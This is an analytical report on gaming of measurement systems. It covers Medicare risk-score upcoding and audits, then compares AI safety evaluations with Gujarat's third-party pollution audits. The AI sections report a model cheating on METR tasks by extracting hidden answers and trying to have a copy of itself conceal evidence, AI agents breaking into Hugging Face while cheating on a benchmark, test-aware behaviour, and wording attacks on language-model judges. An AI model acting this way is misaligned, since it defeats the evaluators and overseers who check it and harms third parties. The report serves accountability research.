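In traditional Medicare, diagnoses do not affect most doctors' pay, so doctors have less reason to record every one. CMS calculates the medical weights from those records, so an insurer that records conditions more thoroughly can receive more than its members cost, even if every code is accurate.

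Suppose 100 out of 200 people have a condition that adds $1,000 a year to each person's costs, and doctors in traditional Medicare record it for only 50 of them. A third of the 150 people without the code also have the condition, so this group costs an average of $333 more per person than people without the condition. The formula builds that $333 into everyone's payment and adds the remaining $667 for each person with the code. In traditional Medicare, these amounts total $100,000, which equals the added cost of the condition. A private insurer with 200 similar members that records all 100 cases receives about $133,000 for the same $100,000 of costs.

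Such an insurer has broken no rule. If its only purpose is to raise the score, this is gaming, though a more complete record may also help a doctor treat the patient. Reporting a disease that the member does not have is input tampering, because the formula works correctly on a false input. Some codes fall between gaming and tampering. The patient may have the condition, but the code can still break Medicare's rules if somebody adds the condition to the notes a year after the visit.

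### How much coding raises the score

*Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) measures the effect of coding by tracking the average risk score across traditional Medicare and private plans as private plans grow. Comparing the two programmes' separate averages would not isolate this effect, because different people choose each one. If scores depended only on health, people who moved from traditional Medicare to private plans would keep the same scores, and the overall average would not change. Geruso and Layton found that it rose as private plans gained members. For example, if 10% of people in an area switch and the overall average rises from 1.00 to 1.01, the scores of those who switched must have risen by about 10%.

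Geruso and Layton estimate that members of private plans have risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have in traditional Medicare. The effect was larger where insurers and doctors were more closely integrated. Insurers want more codes, but doctors write them, so an insurer has more influence when it owns the practice or shares its income with the doctors. The method measures all additional coding and cannot separate true codes from false ones.

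The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, projects in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) that Medicare will spend 14% more on private plans' members in 2026 than it would on the same people in traditional Medicare, a difference of $76 billion. Most of the difference comes from favourable selection, meaning that people who join private plans tend to cost less than their scores predict. Healthcare Dive reports that selection adds 11 percentage points and coding adds 4, and that payments would be 99% of traditional spending without them. One point is worth about $5.4 billion, so selection accounts for roughly $60 billion and coding for $22 billion.

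The 4 points are the excess left after the 5.9% deduction. *New Data Suggests MA Overpayments of $1.2 Trillion Over the Next Decade*, by the budget research group CRFB, gives MedPAC's estimate of the full coding difference as 10.3% in 2026. Multiplying 1.103 by 0.941 gives 1.038, an excess of about 4%.

Insurers and their allies dispute these figures. Buck (2026), writing in *MedPAC* for the Better Medicare Alliance, which advocates for the private plans, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts the coding difference at only 1.5% to 2%. If that is the difference after the deduction, coding still costs $8 billion to $11 billion a year, but if it is the difference before, the deduction already takes back more than coding adds. CMS says its own analysis shows that a 5.9% deduction, the smallest the law allows, is sufficient for 2027.

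MedPAC compares what the government pays for the same people under Medicare Advantage and fee for service. *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service* (Becker's Payer Issues, 2026), a trade news article, quotes an industry statement objecting that this ignores the programme's value to members. Members do receive extra benefits, but whether those are worth the difference in spending is a separate question, and the answer would not reduce any coding error.

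MedPAC says it often cannot identify the separate causes of selection and higher coding with the available data. Its $22 billion estimate for coding therefore measures overpayment, not fraud.

A single deduction for all insurers also does little to discourage additional coding. The insurer in the example above still gains $2,270 from one more diagnosis, compared with about $2,410 without the deduction. An insurer that codes no more heavily than doctors in traditional Medicare also loses 5.9% of its payment. Several commenters therefore asked CMS to set larger deductions for insurers that code more heavily, but it kept the single rate.

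### Chart reviews and home assessments

Insurers can find additional diagnoses in two ways without waiting for a doctor to report them. In a chart review, the insurer or a contractor searches a member's medical records for conditions that no one coded. In a home assessment, a health worker visits the member and lists their conditions. Either can uncover a real disease that a doctor missed. But if a serious diagnosis appears only in one of these reviews and the patient receives no care for it, there is reason to doubt the diagnosis or the need for extra payment.

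The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services has repeatedly questioned home assessments. *Medicare Advantage Under The Microscope*, an article by the law firm Mintz, says the inspector general cited these assessments as a possible weakness of the payment system in a 2025 report to Congress.

Insurers can submit a chart review without linking it to a particular visit, in which case CMS cannot tell which service produced the diagnosis. CMS reported that insurers submitted 88.8 million of these unlinked records for 2024 payments. It tried to match them to visits using the patient, the billing provider and a date within three days, and found no match for about 85%, or some 75 million.

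The result shows that Medicare was accepting diagnoses with very little evidence that anyone had seen the patient, but it does not show that 75 million diagnoses were false. CMS believes that most of the unlinked records should have been either reported as separate visits or linked to a visit already on file.

Insurers can also mislead by acting on only some of what a chart review finds. Suppose a review finds 60 missing diagnoses and 40 reported ones that the records do not support. If the insurer adds the 60 without deleting the 40, its total goes from 20 too low to 40 too high, even if all 60 additions are true. TechTarget's *Aetna to pay $117.7M to settle Medicare Advantage false claims case* reports that the government accused the insurer Aetna of using chart reviews to claim more money but not to identify overpayments. These allegations account for $106.2 million of the settlement.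 The rest concerns morbid obesity codes for people whose recorded body mass index did not support the diagnosis.

### The Kaiser and Villages settlements

In January 2026, five affiliates of the health care group Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million in what was then the largest settlement over Medicare Advantage risk scores, according to Mondaq's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Settle Medicare Risk Adjustment Fraud Case For $556 Million* (2026). The Justice Department alleged that between 2009 and 2018 Kaiser searched its data for possible diagnoses it had not submitted, then encouraged doctors to add them to patients' records, sometimes more than a year after the visit. Kaiser allegedly set targets for these additions, tied doctors' evaluations and financial incentives to them, and ignored warnings from its compliance staff.

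The complaint alleged that Kaiser had added some diagnoses that were wrong and others that were correct but added against the rules, and the court allowed both claims to proceed. The case settled before any court decided whether the allegations were true, and settling is not in itself an admission of guilt.

The Justice Department said the alleged practices brought Kaiser about $1 billion. If that is right, the settlement recovered little more than half of it, so the loss *L* in the incentive condition was smaller than the gain *G* even though the government caught the company. The settlement amount also reflects the government's risk of losing at trial, so it may differ from what Kaiser would have owed after a verdict.

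The case began with lawsuits by whistleblowers, who will receive about $95 million of the settlement. Rewards this large give insiders a strong reason to report their company. Insiders may know about internal targets and ignored warnings that an outside auditor cannot find in a patient's file.

The facts are clearer in the case of The Villages Health System, a medical group in a Florida retirement community, because it reported itself. Mondaq's *The Villages Health System Settles Medicare Advantage Risk-Adjustment Allegations For $541.5 Million* (2026) reports that outside consultants told the group in 2016 and 2019 that it was "undercoding". Staff then began proposing more diagnoses for old visits. In so-called sprints, they picked one category of diagnosis and approached doctors who had previously agreed to add it. A doctor accepted each change before it entered the record.

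The group audited a sample of these codes in August 2024, ended both practices and disclosed the matter that December. Its own coders found that about 54% of the high-risk diagnoses they reviewed for 2023 lacked support, while an outside consultant found that 23% of the codes it reviewed, which had been added after visits, were unsupported. The two reviews covered different sets of diagnoses, so the rates are not directly comparable. In both, the additions appear to have included supported and unsupported codes, which makes this kind of manipulation hard to recognise from the totals alone.

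Some insurers pay medical groups a fixed percentage of their Medicare payments, so a higher risk score increases the income of both. National Law Review's *The Villages Health System $541.5 Million Settlement* reports that The Villages sent invalid diagnosis codes to several insurers, including UnitedHealthcare, Florida Blue and Humana.

The $541.5 million settlement is 1.5 times the estimated $361 million that The Villages received for unsupported diagnoses. Because the group filed for bankruptcy in 2025, the government has a claim for that amount against its remaining assets, and money that the insurers return reduces the claim. As in Shavell's analysis of legal liability, a large penalty has little additional effect on an organisation that cannot pay it.

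### Audits and the fight over extrapolation

CMS checks reported diagnoses through risk adjustment data validation audits. It selects some of an insurer's members and asks the insurer for medical records that support the diagnoses CMS paid for. Coders compare the records with the diagnosis codes, and the insurer has to repay money for any codes the records don't support.

In its audits for the 2020 payment year, CMS is concentrating on members whose diagnoses look most doubtful. Two predictive models rank members by how far their scores are likely to fall in an audit, and CMS samples from those whom either model ranks in the top quarter (Hamilton 2026, *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods And Instructions*). It checks 35, 50, 100 or 200 people per contract, depending on the contract's size.

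The amount CMS can recover depends mostly on whether it extrapolates, that is, applies the error found in the sample to everyone in the group the sample came from. Suppose a contract has 10,000 members in the high-risk group, and an audit of 200 of them finds an average overpayment of $1,000. The insurer repays $10 million if CMS extrapolates, but only $200,000, or 2% of that, if it doesn't. Recovering 2% of the overpayment would do little to deter an insurer, even if CMS audited it every year.

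Smaller samples make extrapolation less reliable. If overpayments in this group have a standard deviation of $3,000, the $10 million estimate has a standard error of about $2.1 million with a sample of 200 members and $5.1 million with a sample of 35. CMS would also overcharge the insurer if it applied the result to low-risk members, because the models flagged the high-risk group for codes that looked doubtful.

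A 2023 CMS rule allowed extrapolation and dropped an allowance called the fee-for-service adjuster. The adjuster is meant to account for errors in the traditional Medicare records from which CMS calculates its weights. Suppose those records contain a code for 100 people, but only 80 of them have the condition, and each real case costs $1,000. The average cost per code is then $800. An insurer whose 80 codes all pass an audit receives $64,000 for patients who cost $80,000.

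The insurers' argument is therefore right for that kind of error. But missing diagnoses in traditional Medicare have the opposite effect, as in the earlier example where the insurer received $133,000 for $100,000 of costs. Whether audited insurers deserve an allowance depends on which kind of error has the larger effect in the real records.

A federal court in Texas struck down the 2023 rule in September 2025, in a case brought by the insurer Humana, but did not settle that question. According to Crowell & Moring's *Court Vacates CMS's 2023 Final Rule on RADV Audits* (2025), the judge found that CMS's reasons for dropping the adjuster were not a "logical outgrowth" of those in its 2018 proposal, so the agency had not followed the required procedure. CMS appealed, and at a hearing on 5 October 2026 the appeal judges seemed hesitant to accept the government's argument (Brewer, *5th Circ. Hints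 CMS Medicare Advantage Rule May Violate APA*, 2026).

The dispute has delayed an expansion of the audits. In 2025 CMS announced that it would audit all eligible contracts every year and speed up the audits for 2018 to 2024. Legal 500's *RADV Returns To Center Stage In CMS's CRUSH Proposed Rule* (2026) reports that CMS has begun audits for all of those years except 2022 but has published no findings. CMS expects to issue the first findings, for 2018 and 2019, by the end of 2026. On 16 November it again proposed to extrapolate without the adjuster, starting with 2018 payments, and it is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

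The delay weakens the deterrent, because an insurer that added doubtful codes for its 2018 payments has had the use of the money for about eight years. Other audits have recovered little compared with the roughly $22 billion a year that coding adds, as implied by MedPAC's estimate. According to Mintz, the inspector general's risk adjustment audits identified $13.6 million in overpayments during one reporting period in 2025. Much of the $22 billion, however, may come from accurate codes, which an audit of medical records would not reject.

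### Changing what the formula accepts

CMS can also change the formula so that additional codes raise payments by less. UT Austin's *Upcoding Inflates Medicare Costs in Excess of 2 Billion* (2015) quotes Geruso's recommendation to give less weight to the conditions that are easiest to manipulate. Hardt and colleagues' weighting rule for strategic applicants follows the same principle.

CMS partly did this in the formula it introduced in 2024 and is keeping for 2027. McDermott Will & Emery's *CMS Finalizes Risk Adjustment Model in 2024 Rate Announcement* explains that all three diabetes categories now have the same weight, so reporting complications no longer raises the medical payment, though the first diabetes diagnosis still does. MedPAC's estimate of the coding difference fell from 12.5% in 2025 to 10.3% in 2026, when the new formula fully replaced the old one. The drop is consistent with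 the change having worked, although other changes in coding may have contributed.

The 2027 rules also restrict chart reviews. CMS will ignore diagnoses from unlinked reviews unless the member was with a different Medicare Advantage company the year before. It allows this exception because the new insurer may have trouble matching a diagnosis to a visit that its competitor paid for. CMS expects the restriction and a minor change on telephone consultations to save $6.84 billion in 2027. Most commenters opposed excluding these diagnoses without exceptions. AHIP (2026), the insurers' trade association, supported limits on unlinked reviews but said that all the proposed changes together would leave the programme short of money.

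Insurers may be able to get around the new rule by linking the same diagnoses to visits and submitting them again, as one commenter told CMS. CMS replied that the rule is meant to produce reliable data, not a particular reduction in scores. But because a link identifies a visit, an auditor can ask for the notes and check whether the doctor recorded the condition, so false links would be riskier for insurers than unlinked codes. Insurers still have a reason to search for codes, since linked chart reviews and home assessments can raise payments.

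### AI in coding and auditing

Insurers can find missing codes without a language model, as Kaiser allegedly did through data mining, but AI can make the search cheaper and extend it to doctors' written notes. Mondaq's *Medicare Advantage Under Continued Scrutiny* describes growing use of AI across the programme and advises companies to build in safeguards. Software could look for unsupported codes as well as missing ones, but the risk comes from insurers that search only for codes that would increase their payments.

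CMS also wants to use AI in its audits. In January 2026, it said it still planned to obtain new technology to support its medical coders, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Doubles Down On RADV Audit Changes* (2026). Certified human coders would make any coding decision that could lead to an overpayment finding.

Samuel Finlayson and colleagues warned in *Science* in 2019 that medical billing gives people a financial motive to deceive AI systems. The Kaiser and Villages cases describe a simpler method that didn't require deceiving a machine. Staff proposed extra codes, doctors accepted them, and the formula raised the payment without using the underlying notes.

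Once a language model checks the notes, their wording alone could change its verdict, as wording has done in laboratory attacks on language-model judges. An insurer that learned which phrases the model accepts as proof of a diagnosis could encourage doctors to use them. Staff at The Villages already did something similar for human readers when they added statements to old records that a doctor had monitored, evaluated or treated the condition.

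CMS's promise that human coders will make the decisions protects insurers if the model wrongly rejects a diagnosis code. The government may still be unprotected if the model wrongly accepts one, because an accepted code leads to no overpayment finding. CMS could reduce this risk by having its coders also check a random sample of the codes the model accepts.

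## Safety tests that AI developers run or pay for

An AI developer has a financial stake in the result when it tests its own model for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping someone build a biological weapon, because the result affects when it can sell the model and to whom. A Medicare insurer is in a similar position when it reports the diagnoses that determine how much it is paid. The main difference is that the AI developer usually profits from a low score rather than a high one.

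### From a test score to a release date

The large developers have written policies that name dangerous abilities in advance and set a threshold for each. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a threshold called Critical for a model's ability to improve AI systems. Staff give a new model tasks that require the ability and score the results. Automated judges produce many of the scores. A program can check whether a practice break-in worked, and a language-model judge can mark a written plan against a rubric. People then weigh the scores with other evidence and decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

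NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes how developers may respond to test results. If a model seems very capable at hacking or biology, the developer might make it refuse certain tasks for the general public. If the model lies or does things that nobody assigned, the developer might disclose the problem or postpone the release. Several rounds of testing and fixing usually come before the final decision.

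Each round takes time, which can be expensive. Suppose a model would earn $100 million a month for a year, and safety work delays it by three months. If the whole year of sales starts later, the developer loses about three months' interest on $1.2 billion, or $30 million at 10% a year. If a rival's next model will make this one obsolete on a fixed date, the developer loses three months of earnings, or $300 million. A developer in a close race will expect to lose something near the higher figure, which is roughly what it could gain from a reassuring test result.

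### Where a developer can influence the result

A developer chooses which abilities to test and which tasks to use, so it can leave an ability out or use tasks too unlike real work to be informative. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that test results rarely reveal much about how a model will behave in other settings. All developers therefore have to pick from imperfect tests, which makes it easy for a dishonest one to find a respectable reason for its choice.

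The developer also decides how hard to try to draw out a model's abilities. Suppose a model breaks into a practice server in 10% of attempts. A single attempt will probably fail, but in ten independent attempts the model would get in at least once 65% of the time. Better tools and prompts can raise the success rate further. A model that refuses hacking tasks may score zero even if it is able to do them, so testers also need a version that does not refuse. A half-hearted test is a form of gaming in which the aim is to lower the score, and it breaks no rule unless the policy says how much effort the testers must make.

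Scores also depend on the grader. A grader that accepts only a complete, working attack gives lower scores than one that gives credit for partial success, and in laboratory tests, changing the prompt template alone changed many verdicts of language-model judges. The developer also chooses what to publish, and can leave out the details a reader would need to notice any of this. At a workshop co-convened by Humane Intelligence, its chief executive, Rumman Chowdhury, criticised a system in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Freedom to Tinker, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)*, 2024).

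A conflict of interest is not evidence that anyone acted on it. The medical group in The Villages admitted that it had submitted unsupported diagnosis codes, but none of the disputes described below includes proof that a developer distorted a safety test to release a model. Developers also have reasons to test honestly, since a harmful model can drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He also accused the company of putting growth and speed ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these allegations.

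### Eleven hours or 270

An evaluator can get very different results from the same test runs by changing one scoring rule. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, found this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the successes and failures to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time.

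Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon under three rules.

| How METR scored the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
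| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

An example shows why the rule for counting cheating matters so much. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluator drops those attempts and 80% if cheating counts as success. The model falls below the 50% line only under the first rule. METR's longest tasks take about a day, so the two higher estimates for Sol also extrapolate far beyond the data. The upper end of the middle estimate's interval, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work.

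How a test should score cheating depends on the test's purpose. Counting it as failure makes sense on a leaderboard, but can hide dangerous abilities in a test meant to find them. A model that breaks into the grading system has failed the coding task, but it has shown a skill that may worry a safety team more. METR's rule gave the least alarming of the three results. This is the rule METR normally uses, not one it chose to suit OpenAI, and it published all three results and said that none was a robust measurement. But a developer that could pick its rule after seeing the results could have defended any of the three, which fixing the rule before the test would prevent.

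METR, the outside evaluator, still concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, the company it was evaluating.

METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had found and reported misbehaviour by the model, including attempts to have another copy of itself conceal evidence. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch this, it would probably also catch something worse. Reporting the misbehaviour also went against OpenAI's immediate interest. But METR warned that a later model with fewer visible problems might have learned to hide them. It said that evaluators cannot rule this out with ordinary pre-release tests and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

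OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. METR says it understood the review to be a check for confidential material and changed none of its conclusions. However, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR had attached a similar notice to its report on an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

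### Factory audits in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when the audited party chooses and pays its auditor, though with factories rather than AI companies. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence.

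The system worked badly in practice. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At the average price paid, many auditors could not have been taking all the readings they reported.

The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for two years. Their sample was all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

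- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A common fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

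Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which made plants look compliant without raising suspicion.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
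|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of the auditors' compliance rate over the colleges', all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although the particle readings show that some auditors still skewed their results. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them under the new system, so better auditors do not explain the improvement.

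About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. Part of this gap comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and it shrinks to 0.11 when the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions. They had the most to fear from honest reports, because the regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases just above it.

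Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They tested the four parts only as a package, so they cannot tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests this part mattered, but every plant in the new system got it at the same time. The researchers doubt that higher pay alone would have helped much, since auditors could have pocketed the money, and re-checks alone would have left them with a reason to build a reputation for leniency. The effects might weaken over time, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

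### What carries over to AI

The experiment suggests a fee that does not depend on the result is only a partial safeguard. An auditor in Gujarat who upset one plant could also lose future work from others. A developer that chooses its evaluator each year has similar power, even if it pays the full pre-agreed fee whatever the report says.

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a security benchmark. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood investigate. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the investigation was planned for two days but took six, over three visits, and the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps.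 They edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments, and OpenAI redacted non-public information. The researchers stood by their findings and said that, apart from those redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their decisions about what to write and redact. Fear of losing access affected the report much as fear of losing a client would, though the researchers wanted to keep investigations possible rather than to earn a fee.

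Random re-checks would be harder to use for AI. The auditors and colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods, so a large and consistent gap between their results was evidence of false reporting. But two honest teams using different scoring rules could have reported 11 hours and 270 hours for Sol, so evaluators would have to agree on the rules before a re-check could expose a dishonest evaluator.

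A re-check is also reliable only if its subject doesn't know it is being tested. Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, which gave plants a chance to run cleaner that day, but the colleges that re-checked their work arrived unannounced. METR observed that Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, a second evaluator who uses similar tests will make the same mistake as the first.

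The researchers in Gujarat could also draw on dozens of audit firms, but there are few AI evaluators. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes them as small, mostly nonprofit groups. A public body could still assign evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers, but it could not rotate them often, because each would need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for auditors who need that time. The dirtiest factories in Gujarat cleaned up because a regulator could cut off their electricity. An accurate report on a dangerous model would do much less if nobody had the power and the will to act on it.

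### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, where they could follow a model's training as well as test the finished product. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access".

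Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. An open letter from a group of evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture does not meet. The arrangement resembles the old system in Gujarat, except that the evaluator's parent company could lose a business partnership as well as a fee. This is a conflict of interest, though there is no sign so far that it has affected Faculty's findings. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

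On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with now controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. Reuters does not say which of these groups Faculty belongs to. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

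### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. Apollo Research is studying whether models try to undermine developers' methods for controlling them. METR is assessing the alignment and monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire is analysing models during training. ITPro reports that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish its findings.

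Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI are the most detailed. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI. OpenAI chooses which employees they may interview and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. In return, Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so that readers who know it could not see certain records will not mistake its silence about them for approval.

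Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that the company being investigated should not have the final say over much of the investigation. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, so the magazine may have a conflict of interest, but much of its argument is based on the published terms. Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed in October.

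In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that person. Von Arx says that evaluators learn from interviews what they have overlooked. The rule makes this less likely, because OpenAI would know about the contact before the employee could discuss a complaint in any detail.

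OpenAI responds that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Depending on the project, its assessors get access to model versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems, far more than METR had when it tested Sol. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and their planned work, but says the programme falls short of Altman's promise of employee-like access.

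OpenAI had dismissed three employees shortly before these agreements. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. The public evidence does not show who is right. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders. If so, the interviews that OpenAI does permit may reveal less.

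### State laws and the White House accord

Anthropic and OpenAI can end or narrow these programmes when they like, but Illinois's SB 315, the AI Safety Measures Act, will legally require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor may not have any financial interest in the developer apart from a fee, which may not depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The developer must also give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted copies of documents that it publishes in redacted form, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

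If a court reads "financial interest" broadly, these rules would exclude an auditor with a business relationship like Accenture's with Anthropic. They still let developers choose their own auditors, a practice that the Gujarat experiment replaced with random assignment.

The scope of the audit may be another weakness. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says that the auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the act. Much of the act requires a developer to write a safety framework and follow it, so a developer could set undemanding tests and still follow its framework perfectly. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audits as examining model risks and mitigations, so an auditor may have some room to question the tests themselves.

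The penalties are small for companies of this size. Carahsoft, a firm that sells technology to governments, lists a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The developer in the earlier example stands to earn $100 million a month, or more than $3 million a day. If a misleading audit let it release a month earlier, it would still be well ahead after paying the maximum fine, unless it also lost customers or faced other lawsuits.

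California took a different approach in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two acts. SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, describes the acts as infrastructure for future audit requirements. If California later makes audits compulsory, a public body could assign auditors from the registry.

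The White House accord of 29 September is the least specific. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, which commits their companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, and Reuters reports that it does not specify how the reviews should work. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord.

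The table compares these arrangements with the Gujarat reform. It omits California's acts because they set rules for assessors and do not arrange a particular assessment.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Faculty | Anthropic | Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's, with details unsettled in October | Anthropic may approve reports by evaluators new to it |
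| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | Funding of evaluators was an open question in October | Varies by assessor, with limits on staff interviews | Assessors publish findings, and OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer, with a fee that cannot depend on the result | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | A high-level summary within 30 days |
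| White House accord | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Gujarat reform | Researchers, at random | A common fund | Pollution measurements at the plant | Reports go to the regulator |

### Trade secrets, security and cost

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Source code and training methods can be worth a great deal to a competitor, whereas a sample of waste water reveals little that a competitor could use. An evaluator who works at two companies could carry ideas from one to the other, even unintentionally, and each additional person with access to a model creates another opportunity for theft. METR, which has worked under such limits, considers it very reasonable for developers to check reports for sensitive information.

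Some of the proposed protections, however, would make evaluations worse. According to Reuters, the developers have discussed having their employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. An employee is less likely to report a problem while a colleague is watching. The ban would protect secrets but make experienced evaluators even scarcer.

Critics want broader access because an evaluator may be unable to judge a risk without the information that a developer most wants to protect. For example, if a training method taught a model to hide its mistakes, an evaluator could hardly explain the danger without describing the method.

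Cost is a stronger objection to a long review after training than to an embedded review. Evaluators who follow a model from the beginning can do much of their work during training, so they need not add three months at the end, but they still need many hours of skilled work. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Hiring more human reviewers would be very cheap compared with a delay that costs $100 million a month, but enough people with the right skills may be hard to find.

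A developer can also protect its secrets without deciding alone what the public may know. Illinois partly achieves this by giving the auditor unredacted material and requiring the developer to keep the full audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. But DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. If an official could read it under a duty of confidentiality, competitors would learn nothing, and someone with no stake in the release could check whether each redaction hid a trade secret or a bad result.

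## Audit logs, independent oversight and access control compared

The table lists the main known or suspected cases of manipulation, including a data science contest, a bribery scheme at Amazon and a corruption investigation in Albania.

| Case | Who gained or stood to gain | Point of attack | Sum at stake | Who noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in résumés | Applicants | Submission | A job | Researchers | No reported action |
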